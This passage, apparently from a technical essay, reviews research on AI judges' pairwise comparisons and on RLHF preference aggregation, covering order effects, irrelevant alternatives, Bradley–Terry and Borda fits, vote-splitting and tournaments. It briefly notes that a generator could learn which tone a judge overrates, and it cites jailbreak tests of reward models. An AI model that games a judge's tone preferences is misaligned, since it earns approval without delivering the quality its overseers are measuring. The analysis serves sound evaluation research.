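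Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, found a similar advantage even though their judges graded answers rather than picking a winner. They collected pairs of answers in 47 language varieties and had eight AI judges grade each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone. The judges saw one answer at a time in one condition and both answers together in the other. The researchers inferred each judge's preference from its grades. When the judges saw both answers, they matched the human preference 10 to 18 percentage points more often. GPT-4.1's agreement, for example, rose from 41.7% to 59.2%.

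This is good evidence that the gain comes from judging both outputs together, because the judges gave pointwise scores in both conditions. Their preferences hardly improved when Whitehouse and colleagues showed them three graded examples of other answers instead of the rival answer. However, the people who supplied the reference labels had also seen both answers together, which may favour a judge that works the same way. 59.2% is also not very impressive, even with a tie as a third possible verdict.

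The advantage of comparing disappeared when Landesberg ran a stricter test with four answers, which make six possible pairs. The table shows recovery for each method:

| Judge | Four separate scores | All six comparisons | Only four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 requests) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (40 requests) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Making all six comparisons also used more than twice as much text, and so cost more. But this test is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is nearly four times its result on the 5,000 requests, so the 40 requests, or the way he tested them, can't be typical. In a larger analysis of 3,741 requests, however, comparisons did better, with a recovery of 51.3% against 20.7% for separate scores, although almost none of those requests had all six comparisons. A developer who plans to choose among four answers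 should probably test the judge on choosing among four, because its accuracy on pairs isn't enough to tell which method will work better.

### Differences that shouldn't matter

A judge that can detect small improvements may also respond to small differences unrelated to quality. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a collection of test conversations, and recorded which answer each of four Llama and Qwen judges preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, use more words or flatter the user, and the judges evaluated the pairs again. About 35% of the verdicts flipped when the judges compared the answers directly, but only 9% when they scored them separately. Larger size did not prevent flips, as Llama-3.3-70B flipped in 37.8% of comparisons and a Llama model with about a twentieth as many parameters flipped in 32.8%.

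Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap* (2024), likewise argue that pairwise comparison amplifies the biases of AI judges.

The 9% makes separate scoring look more reliable than it is, though, because these judges also gave equal scores to most of the evenly matched pairs. A judge that rarely scores two answers differently will rarely flip, and one that gave every answer 5 out of 7 would never flip.

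Some of the 35% may also have been justified. No program can check that a rewritten conversation has changed only in tone. If o3-mini made a poor answer clearer as well as more confident, the judges had a reason to change their verdict. Such improvements are unlikely to explain the whole result, because Tripathi and colleagues found the same leanings on a second set of answers. For that set, a program could check whether each answer followed the formatting instructions, and the judges had been told to consider nothing else.

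All these results fit together if comparing magnifies every difference, relevant or not. Suppose B deserves 7.3 out of 10 and A deserves 7.0. A judge that scores them separately, in whole numbers, gives both a 7. A judge that compares them can see that B is slightly better. Now rewrite A in a confident tone that the judge overrates by 0.4. The separate scores are still 7 and 7, but in a direct comparison A now wins by 7.4 to 7.3. The sensitivity that found the better plan in the first case picked the worse one in the second. (A tone worth two whole points to the judge would fool it either way.)

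So the better method depends on how the two outputs differ. In most of Landesberg's pairs, one answer was better. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added something irrelevant to one side, so their 35% is closer to the error rate that might occur if a generator had learned which tone the judge favors than to the rate to expect on ordinary pairs. Two plans from such a generator could differ more in polish than in substance, which would make direct comparisons riskier for the manager.

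### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan's repeated trials used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. He also had both models score each answer individually, fifty times. On a ten-point scale, the average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. He concludes that these judges often name a winner when their own scores give little evidence of a difference.

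His statistical test doesn't quite show this. He tested whether one model's answers scored higher than the other's across all 29 questions. They didn't, but there could still be a real difference on each question if some differences favor one model and some favor the other. He estimates that repeated scores for a single answer have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The gap between two averages of fifty scores then has a standard error of 0.6 × √(2/50), or 0.12, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The gaps he found are two to four times larger, so some are probably real. A direct comparison may be detecting them, though they could be too small to matter or reflect tone rather than quality.

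The manager can reduce the randomness by asking several times and taking the majority. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of fifty verdicts 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of about three verdicts raised the match to 90%, and eleven raised it to 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took fifteen verdicts to reach 90%. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

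Repeating the question many times still measures only one judge's opinion under one wording. The two judges' majority verdicts disagreed on 7 of the 29 pairs. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Repeating a comparison doesn't remove an order effect either, unless the order changes too. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) gave models pairs of options from multiple-choice exams. GPT-4o chose the same option in both orders only 67.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. That figure overstates the problem, because half of the pairs consisted of two wrong answers, neither better than the other. Norman and colleagues found almost no order effect in the more recent Claude Opus 4.6.

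An apparent order effect may reflect a different preference. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to "A" on 21 of 29 questions, and he reads this as a preference for the first answer. But "A" is also his label for the answers GPT-4o-mini had written, so, as he acknowledges, the judge may have been favouring its own model family.

Christiano's correction averages over both orders of presenting the two outputs, which corrects for a constant order effect. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges' probabilities, but the corrected verdicts can still be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

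A judge's stated uncertainty can also help identify its mistakes. Landesberg asked for a 95% range along with each score. On average, replacing the judge's pick with the best answer would gain 3.6 times as much for the fifth of requests with the widest ranges as for the fifth with the narrowest. The manager could therefore use the ranges to decide which pairs to read herself. But the ranges were too narrow, and only 74% of them contained the label. Asking the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy on 300 requests from 39% to 35%.

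### When someone adds a third option

A judge that gave the same verdict fifty times in both orders might still change it after reading plan C. Rajput and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this on Jev, the model that sorts texts into categories. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules in advance, then made almost 300,000 requests at a cost of about $7. The three authors give their affiliation as AltSlate Labs LLP, and the company TypeSafe provides Jev. Claude helped with the design and the analysis code, and a separate run of Claude recomputed the main figures, so this check was less independent than one by an outside researcher.

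Jev gives slightly different probabilities each time, and a careless test would count this noise as an effect of the added option. Rajput and colleagues therefore ran every set of options twice and subtracted the noise. If L is the logarithm of the odds between the right category and its strongest rival, they computed for each text

y = (L<sub>3</sub> − L<sub>2</sub>)² − ½(n<sub>3</sub>² + n<sub>2</sub>²)

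where the subscripts give the number of options and each n is the difference between two runs of the same set. If the third option has no effect, y averages zero. It averaged more than zero for every kind of added option.

Some of the change was reasonable. In one test, the third option was a paraphrase of the wrong category. Before it was added, Jev gave the right category 65.6% on average and the wrong one 34.4%. Under Luce's rule, the right category would have dropped to about 49% because the wrong one was now listed twice. Jev kept it at 64.0% and split the rest between the two wordings of the wrong category, with 23.6% for the original and 12.4% for the paraphrase. The manager did something similar when she treated a retitled copy of plan B as the same plan.

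The effect of unrelated options is harder to defend. Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list to 255 categories, mostly from other subjects. With that list, the typical shift was large enough to change odds of 2 to 1 into about 5.5 to 1 or 0.7 to 1. On average, the shift lowered the odds of the right answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

The first choice was more stable than the probabilities. On the banking questions, adding one category changed the first choice in 5 to 6% of cases. That rose to about 15% when the added category was a paraphrase, which could become the first choice. Repeating the question with nothing added changed the first choice in about 1% of cases. So a third option would be a bigger problem for a developer who compares Jev's probabilities across different lists than for someone who only wants a winner.

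Jev lost 8.7 percentage points of accuracy overall when it scored the options one by one, and almost 16 points with 128 categories. A judge that looks at one option at a time can't be influenced by the others, but it also can't use them to notice a difference. Landesberg's pairs showed a similar trade-off.

Rajput and colleagues' results for two other models suggest that the way a judge reads its options matters. Adding an option barely changed the odds from Kev-4B, which scores each option independently. With a Qwen model that had all the options in its prompt, a single added option typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three. AI judges also read outputs together in one prompt, but the Qwen model was small and lacked the later training that judges usually have, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

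*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeats the test on an open model that also sorts texts. In its basic version, each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the right answer over its rival by 1.3 to 1.7. Longer lists favoured the right answer in this model, but unrelated additions eventually worked against the right answer in Jev, so a developer couldn't use one rule to correct for list length in every model.

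A judge that always reads exactly two outputs avoids this problem, because its verdict on A and B can't depend on a plan C that isn't in the prompt. The risk returns when the manager adds C to the same prompt and assumes the verdict on A and B will stay the same.

### Decoys and other context

An option that nobody should choose can also bias an AI model's choice between the others. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters. In one example, the first nurse had three years' experience of clinical decisions and six of patient care, and the second had six and three. A third candidate, the decoy, had two and five, so she had less of both kinds of experience than the first nurse but more patient care experience than the second.

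Adding a decoy of this kind made the models more likely to choose the candidate who beat it, for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4. Warning the models about decoys didn't prevent this. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. However, the candidates were little more than pairs of numbers, the format in which decoys work best on people.

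Zhao and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, rank the four answers to each of 1,140 exam questions, then removed one answer and asked for a new ranking. On a scale where 1 means that the remaining answers kept their order, GPT-4o averaged about 0.8 when the removed answer was wrong and 0.66 when it was right. The lower figure is less worrying because the three remaining answers were all wrong and had no correct order. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness, but Yagubyan found that verdicts can still vary after that, so some of the changes may be noise.

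All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including the much newer GPT 5.4, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The study changed the story around the choice but kept the two products the same. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the story suggested pleasure as when it suggested a practical need. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably more consistent.

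Such a shift isn't always a mistake. Someone buying a treat has good reason to care more about quality than someone replacing an empty jar of jam, so "better" can mean different things in the two stories. The shift is harder to justify when the buyer pays with a gift card instead of from a bank account and keeps whatever is left over. The price is the same either way, but the models chose the expensive product 36% more often with the gift card. Sun and colleagues didn't add a third product, so their results show only that recent models are sensitive to context.

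There is much less evidence on how third options affect judgments of open-ended outputs such as the hospital's plans. The closest test is still the one in which Tripathi and colleagues swapped the third of three answers, and some of the reversals they saw may have been ordinary variation between runs.

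## What happens when pairwise preferences are turned into a score for every output?

A judge who sees only plans A and B isn't influenced by plan C. But developers rarely train a generator on one judge's verdict. They fit a reward model to thousands of verdicts from many judges, and C can change how that model ranks A and B, even if no judge has changed her mind about them.

### From verdicts to scores

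Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a score r, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)))

If outputs A and B have equal scores, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A's score is 1 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher. The odds that A is preferred to B are exp(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) to 1.

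To fit the model, developers look for the scores that would have made the judges' actual verdicts most likely. If B beat A in three comparisons out of five, the best fit puts B ahead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41, because that lead gives B a 60% chance. With thousands of texts, a computer adjusts the reward model in small steps to reduce

loss = −Σ ln P(winner beats loser),

where the sum covers every comparison in the data. The reward model is usually a language model that reads a text and returns a number, so it can also score texts that nobody has compared.

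If one set of scores really did generate all the verdicts, it would hardly matter which comparisons the developers collect. If A beats C by 3 to 1 and C beats B by 2 to 1, A must beat B by 6 to 1, because differences in score add and so the odds multiply. A chain through plan D would give the same 6 to 1. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that enough comparisons from a single person who chooses in this way would reveal all her scores, except for a constant that could be added to all of them.

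The developers need enough verdicts, and a chain of comparisons linking any two outputs. If one group of outputs happened to win every comparison with the rest, the best fit would push the gap between the two groups' scores towards infinity. But with plenty of data from one Bradley–Terry model, adding plan C does no harm and gives the developers another way to measure the gap between A and B.

### When the judges differ

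*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when verdicts depend on something the reward model can't see, which the paper calls hidden context. This could be who the judge is, what day it is, or whether she was told to judge helpfulness or safety.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college applications and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most of these customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, although some students can't afford college without it.

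Suppose the information adds 10 points for the 20% of students who are poor and subtracts 1 point for the others, who find it annoying. On average it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the output that includes it loses 80% of comparisons. If it added only 3 points for the poor students, the average would be −0.2, and the comparisons would come out the same. No method could get both cases right from these comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when there is hidden context, no fixed rule for learning from comparisons will always rank outputs by their average value.

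What the Bradley–Terry fit does instead is count wins. If every pair comes up equally often, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores put the outputs in order of their Borda count, the average chance of beating another output in the pool:

BC(a) = (1/m) Σ P(a beats b)

Here m is the number of outputs, and the sum is over every possible opponent b. The five doctors who gave 2, 1 and 0 points to three plans used the same rule, because each gave a plan one point for every plan she ranked below it.

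This is because, at the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each output as it actually had. An output with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so it has more predicted wins in total and must also have had more actual wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every output. An output's win count includes wins against every other output in the pool, so the pool can affect which of two outputs ranks higher.

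### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five judges rank three colours just as the five doctors first ranked their plans. Two judges rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

With only red and blue in the pool, blue wins by 3 to 2 and gets the higher score. If green is added and all five judges compare every pair, red has 7 wins, blue has 6 and green has 2. Red now gets the highest score, even though no judge has changed her preference between red and blue.

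The fitted scores are 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green, if we set green at zero. They don't match the verdicts very well:

| Comparison | Share of judges who prefer the first colour | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

Three scores can't reproduce all three results. Red beats green by more than blue does, which suggests that red is better than blue, but blue wins when the two are compared directly. The fitted scores are a compromise between these results, and they wrongly put red above blue.

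Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked that this also happens in training. They used Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and 2,048 artificial comparisons, in each of which a randomly selected judge compared two randomly selected colours. After ordinary training with a reward model, Gemma nearly always answered "blue" when the data covered red and blue, but "red" when the data also covered green. A second copy, which they trained to imitate a voting rule called maximal lotteries, nearly always answered "blue" with both sets of data.

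The reversal therefore occurs in a real training run, but the outputs were single words and the judges were invented, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often it happens with real data. Developers usually penalize a generator for moving far from its original behaviour, which would make the swing less extreme.

Red isn't obviously the wrong answer, either. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think a trained model should give the answer that most people put first. But two of the five judges rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. If each step down the ranking lowers an answer's value by the same amount for every judge, red has the higher total value.

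But the number of steps depends on the pool. Suppose the developers add yellow instead of green. The three judges who like blue rank yellow between blue and red, and the other two judges rank it last. Blue now has 8 wins and red has 4. Where a judge ranks a third colour may reveal something about how strongly she feels about the first two, but it also depends on which colour the developers happened to include.

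How often each pair comes up also matters. Suppose the judges compare red with green as often as they compare blue with green. If we solve for the best fit again, blue comes first when more than half of all the comparisons are between red and blue, and red comes first when fewer than half are. With the same five judges and three colours, the developers could get either winner, depending on how their software picks the pairs.

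The judges could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the three who prefer blue falsely choose green over red, blue leads with 6 wins, followed by green with 5 and red with 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives judges an incentive to do this. These three would gain nothing by lying if the pool contained only red and blue.

### Near-copies

Language models often give the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the pool of colours contains extra shades of red that no judge can tell apart, so each judge picks between them at random. Every added shade gives blue 3 more wins but gives each existing red only 2½ on average. With four shades, blue has 15 wins and each red averages 14½, so blue is first again.

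Copies of green have the opposite effect. With ten greens and one red, red has 52 wins and blue has 33. A generator that produces many versions of one idea can therefore change how two other ideas compare, even if all its versions are equal in quality.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed a condition for resisting such copies. Hollender and Kraiczy report in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) that the three found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that it satisfies the condition. In the colour example, giving each of the four reds a quarter of the usual weight would restore the original result.

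Somebody has to decide what counts as a copy, though. Two plans for text reminders that differ only in wording clearly should count as copies. A plan that also includes phone calls to patients who can't read text messages is a harder case. If the patients who need those calls are among the judges, they will think it is a different plan.

### More than two outputs at a time

Some developers ask judges to pick a favourite from a longer menu. The formula then becomes

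P(judge picks a) = exp(r<sub>a</sub>) ÷ Σ exp(r<sub>b</sub>),

where the sum covers everything on the menu. This formula builds in Luce's version of IIA, the one about odds. The colour example broke Arrow's version, the one about groups. So a reward model can assume one version of IIA while the procedure that fits it violates another.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shows that the assumption can make a reward model give a higher score to the kind of answer that only a minority wants. Suppose that 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a long one, and they choose from two short answers and one long one. If those who want a short answer split evenly, the short answers get 30% of the votes each and the long one gets 40%. The best-fitting reward model then scores the long answer above each short one by ln(40/30),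 or 0.29. If people had seen only one answer of each kind, the short one would have scored higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41.

Since the generator writes the menus, this gets worse as the generator gets better at writing what most people like. Say a share q of its outputs is of the popular kind, and each menu has k outputs. In a simplified model with two kinds of people and two kinds of output, Xu and colleagues prove that training favours the unpopular kind if the share of people who prefer the popular one is below

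F = (q − q<sup>k</sup>) ÷ (1 − q<sup>k</sup> − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>)

If 80% of the generator's outputs are of the popular kind, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Outputs on each menu | Share of people who must prefer the popular kind |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 8 | 76% |

With four outputs on each menu, a 60% majority isn't enough, and the trained generator ends up writing almost only what the other 40% want.

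Xu and colleagues also tested this on real text, with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. They used GPT-4 to simulate the judges, asking it to choose the more concise answer 30% of the time and the more informative one 70%. It chose GPT-4's answers in about 70% of cases.

A reward model trained on pairs matched the judges' preference about 70% of the time. One trained on menus with three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer matched it less than half the time. Vote-splitting again explains the difference. When three answers share 70% of the votes, each gets about 23%, which is less than the 30% for the single rival. The experiment used one question and artificial judges, although Xu and colleagues say that other questions gave similar results.

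In their analysis, ordinary RLHF did not have this problem when it used pairs. Neither did direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the generator on comparisons without a separate reward model. But the analysis covered only two kinds of output and people who care only about which kind they get, so the reversal of red and blue could not occur. Pairs prevent vote-splitting in these methods, but the fitted ranking can still depend on the pool.

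Even vote-splitting can return if the training method changes. Xu and colleagues examine two methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, that base a text's score on the probability that the generator writes it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another, and each idea has ten possible wordings. Inclusive learning then gives the ideas 60% and 40% of the generator's outputs, as intended. But if the less popular idea has 100 wordings, the popular one's share falls to 13%. Each wording of the less popular idea still gets two-thirds as much probability as each wording of the popular one, and the less popular idea now has ten times as many wordings. Since a long answer can be worded in more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect these methods to favour long answers.

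### When the learner is wrong about the options

Researchers have studied a related problem in robots that learn from watching people. A robot sees what someone chose but may have to guess what else she could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes she noticed both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

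Freedman and colleagues measured the harm of being wrong about a person's options by simulating a robot crossing square grids with patches of lava. The robot saw a route that a simulated person had chosen and tried to work out what she cared about, using a list of the routes it assumed she could have taken. In most trials, errors in this list didn't lead to worse routes. But the average loss was 2.06 points when the list lacked some of her options and included a better route that she didn't have. The average loss was 0.23 points when the list included all of her options as well as the better route.

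The worst mistakes happened when the best route on the person's list was the worst on the robot's. She might choose a long route through lava because her only alternative went through even more lava. If the robot's list included shorter and safer routes, it inferred that she liked long walks and lava, when she actually disliked both.

Pairwise comparison largely avoids this problem because the developers know exactly which two outputs they showed. Freedman and colleagues make the same point about comparisons between two routes. But the method still depends on the judge reading both outputs. If the hospital manager reads only the summary of a long plan and picks the other one, she is like the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts, and the reward model will be trained as if she had compared both plans in full.

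### How much harm can this do?

Gölz and colleagues ask how far average satisfaction can fall below the best possible when a developer has only comparisons. They measure a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves. Values run from 0 to 1. Each person chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, where the number β sets how reliably she picks the answer she values more. At β = 5, she picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time.

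People sometimes choose the answer they like less, and this is useful because they do it more often when they hardly care, so their choices show how strong their preferences are. In the Pell Grant example, with 10 points as the full range from 0 to 1 and β set to 5, a richer student leaves the information out only 62% of the time. If the information is worth 10 points to poor students, they almost always choose it, and it wins 50.1% of all comparisons. If it is worth 3 points to them, it wins 46.6%. The two cases gave identical results when everyone chose with certainty, but now the results differ, and in each case the majority favours the answer with the higher average value.

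This doesn't always work. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) ÷ (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. Nash learning from human feedback, a method closely related to maximal lotteries, reaches this limit. For ordinary RLHF, the worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large, though it still can't exceed some multiple of β².

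The gap widens when developers limit how far training can move the generator from its original behaviour, as they usually do. The worst case for RLHF can then grow exponentially with β, and β no longer bounds it if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases. Both results compare each method with the best generator allowed by the same limit, so they leave out any loss in quality caused by the limit itself. They also describe worst cases, and a method with a bad worst case may still do well on the preferences people actually have.

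Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ordinary fit normally ranks outputs by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to the value of every output, independently for each one. The manager's random misreadings of plans might meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because the disagreement there is about one particular kind of answer.

Total wins will agree with the majority's verdict on two outputs if the one that wins their head-to-head comparison also does at least as well as the other against every third output. Adding more outputs can't reverse the order as long as this pattern holds. Blue and red didn't meet this condition, because blue beat red but did worse than red against green. Many pools may come close to meeting it, for example when one answer is accurate and the others contain progressively more mistakes that every judge can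 see.

Xiao and colleagues try to reconcile RLHF's practical success with its theoretical failures in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). Hollender and Kraiczy describe it as an analysis of RLHF when a single person labels each comparison. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, also differs from the colour example in that each conversation comes with just two possible replies. The pool can therefore influence a comparison only through other conversations whose replies the reward model treats as similar. The Borda theorem doesn't cover this because it gives every output its own score.

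### Reward models that can't fit everything

A reward model has to score new texts, so it can't store a separate number for each one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple kind of reward model that scores each output by a weighted sum of its features. The paper proves that the Bradley–Terry fit can then violate unanimity by scoring B above A even though every judge prefers A. The fit can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when other weights would agree with the majority on all of them. A plain Borda count never violates unanimity, so the unanimity failure comes from requiring scores to be weighted sums of features.

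Hollender and Kraiczy explain how it can happen even with one judge. Suppose the model scores plans on speed and safety, and this judge cares twice as much about safety:

| Plan | Speed | Safety | Value to the judge (½ × speed + safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| H | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the total size of the weights is limited, the model reduces its loss most by separating G clearly from the other two. It can do this by putting nearly all the weight on speed. But H is slightly slower than I, so H scores below I when it should score above it.

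No developer would set that limit for a single, perfectly consistent judge. But when judges disagree, large weights make the model confidently wrong about some of their verdicts, which has much the same effect as a limit.

Unanimity can still fail when the reward model is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for more complicated formulas, as long as their complexity is fixed in advance, and for small neural networks. They suspect this is also true of the much larger networks that developers use, but they haven't proved it. Their proofs construct examples where the fit fails, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

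They show that changing the data can restore unanimity for the simple weighted scores. This works if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between outputs equally (faster but less safe, safer but slower, and so on) and all the differences are the same size. Covering the directions equally isn't enough if the sizes vary. A developer can rescale the differences to the same size, but may need to collect more comparisons to cover the directions. Even with such data, the fit can go against a majority. Ge and colleagues have a voting rule for weighted scores that satisfies both the unanimity and majority conditions, but it would replace the usual method of minimizing a loss.

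Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a less ambitious remedy, in which the reward model shows where the judges disagree. Their version gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some judges looked for the more helpful reply and others for the more harmless one. They did not tell the reward model which standard each judge had used. They checked how often it scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

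An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of these requests. One version of the new model did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked replies by their average score. Ranking them by a score near the bottom of each reply's range reduced the figure to 13.4%, because replies that were helpful but dangerous had very low bottom scores. This version chose the more helpful reply to ordinary requests 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This is a good result for safety, where developers may want a serious objection from a few judges to count for more than mild approval from the rest, but the same method would be a poor way to settle matters of taste.

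Pairwise data therefore solves the problem for a single verdict. Developers know which two outputs the judge was comparing, and in ordinary RLHF, near-copies of an output can't split her vote. But when developers combine verdicts from people who disagree, the scores of A and B again depend on which other outputs are in the data and how often each pair appears. Developers can test for this by removing some outputs, refitting the reward model and checking whether the order of A and B reverses, but they can't run that test for a plan the system has never written.

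## Can repeated comparisons find the best output in a set nobody can list?

If the manager doesn't much like plan A or plan B, she can ask the system for more plans and keep comparing. If her verdicts are always right, she can find the best of n plans in n − 1 comparisons by comparing the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on through the last plan. No method can do it in fewer, because every plan except the best has to lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser.

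This gives her the best of the plans the system wrote, and she can estimate whether it is worth asking for another. If the drafts are independent, the next one is as likely as any earlier one to be the best of them all, so after n drafts it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of beating her current favourite. That chance is one in nine after eight drafts and 1% after 99.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the best plan wins each comparison only 80% of the time. In a knockout tournament among eight plans, it has to win three matches, so its chance of winning the tournament is 0.8³, or 51%. Among 64 plans, it has to win six matches, and its chance drops to 26%.

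The manager's habit of keeping a running favourite takes the same number of comparisons but works less well, because an early plan has to beat every later one to win. If the plans arrive in random order, the best plan is the final favourite 42% of the time with eight plans and only 6% with 64.

She can improve the odds by asking the judge several times about each match and taking the majority:

| Votes per match | Best plan wins a match | Best plan wins among 8 | Best plan wins among 64 |
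|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 3 | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| 5 | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| 11 | 99% | 97% | 93% |

These figures assume that each vote independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. More votes don't correct a mistake that every vote repeats, such as one caused by a preference for a confident tone.

A round-robin, which compares every plan with every other, handles such fixed mistakes better. It takes 28 comparisons for eight plans and 2,016 for 64, but one bad verdict no longer eliminates the best plan. Among 64 plans, the best wins about 50 of its 63 comparisons on average. If the others are all equally good, each wins about 31 on average and the highest total among them is about 40, so the best plan nearly always finishes first. But if the second-best plan also beats the rest 80% of the time, it averages 49.8 wins against 50.4 for the best, a difference too small to separate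 them reliably.

A knockout with 32 votes per match would use the same 2,016 comparisons. That would be a good use of them if the judge's errors were random. If the judge is consistently wrong about certain pairs, comparing each plan with many others is better than comparing the same pair 32 times.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yanxi Chen and colleagues that proves limits on how often knockout and league tournaments fail. The proof requires a generator that sometimes writes a correct answer and a judge that does better than chance when it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one.

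Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Qian and colleagues estimated a reliability factor for each AI judge from the comparisons alone, and gave less weight to judges whose verdicts were inconsistent. The correlation with human ratings rose slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505 for summaries and from 0.585 to 0.599 for dialogue. They warn that if most of the judges consistently prefer long answers, the weighting may not remove this preference. Without outside labels, nobody can tell whether a consistent majority is right or shares a bias.

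### When a rejected option is gone for good

The manager can put a plan aside and come back to it, but the employer in the secretary problem, a famous puzzle in mathematics, can't return to an applicant she has rejected. She knows that she will interview n applicants in random order. After each interview she knows only how that applicant ranks against the earlier ones, and she has to hire or reject the applicant at once. She counts hiring anyone but the best as a failure.

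Her best strategy is to reject the first r applicants, however good they are, and then hire the next one who is better than all of them. The best applicant comes in position k with probability 1/n. If k is greater than r, this applicant gets the job only if the best of the k − 1 earlier applicants was among the first r, which has probability r/(k − 1). Adding up the possible positions gives

chance of hiring the best = (r/n) × [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)]

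With eight applicants, she should reject the first three, which gives her a 41% chance of hiring the best one. When n is large, the formula is close to −x ln x, where x is the share of applicants she automatically rejects. This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 37%, and her chance of success is then also 1/e. So she has about a 37% chance of hiring the best of a million applicants.

Best-of-n selection is much easier because the developer keeps all the candidates. A perfect judge finds the best of eight drafts every time and has no reason to throw away the first three. The manager's position is more like the employer's if each plan depends on an offer that expires, such as a supplier's one-day price.

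Even then, the other assumptions may not hold. She may not know how many offers will come. If the system improves its plans in response to her comments, the plans don't arrive in random order. And a hospital wouldn't consider its second-best plan worthless. An employer who wants a good average rank should use a different rule, which gets her roughly the fourth-best applicant on average, even from a very long list. In both versions, "best" means the best of those who turn up.

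### When the verdicts go round in a circle

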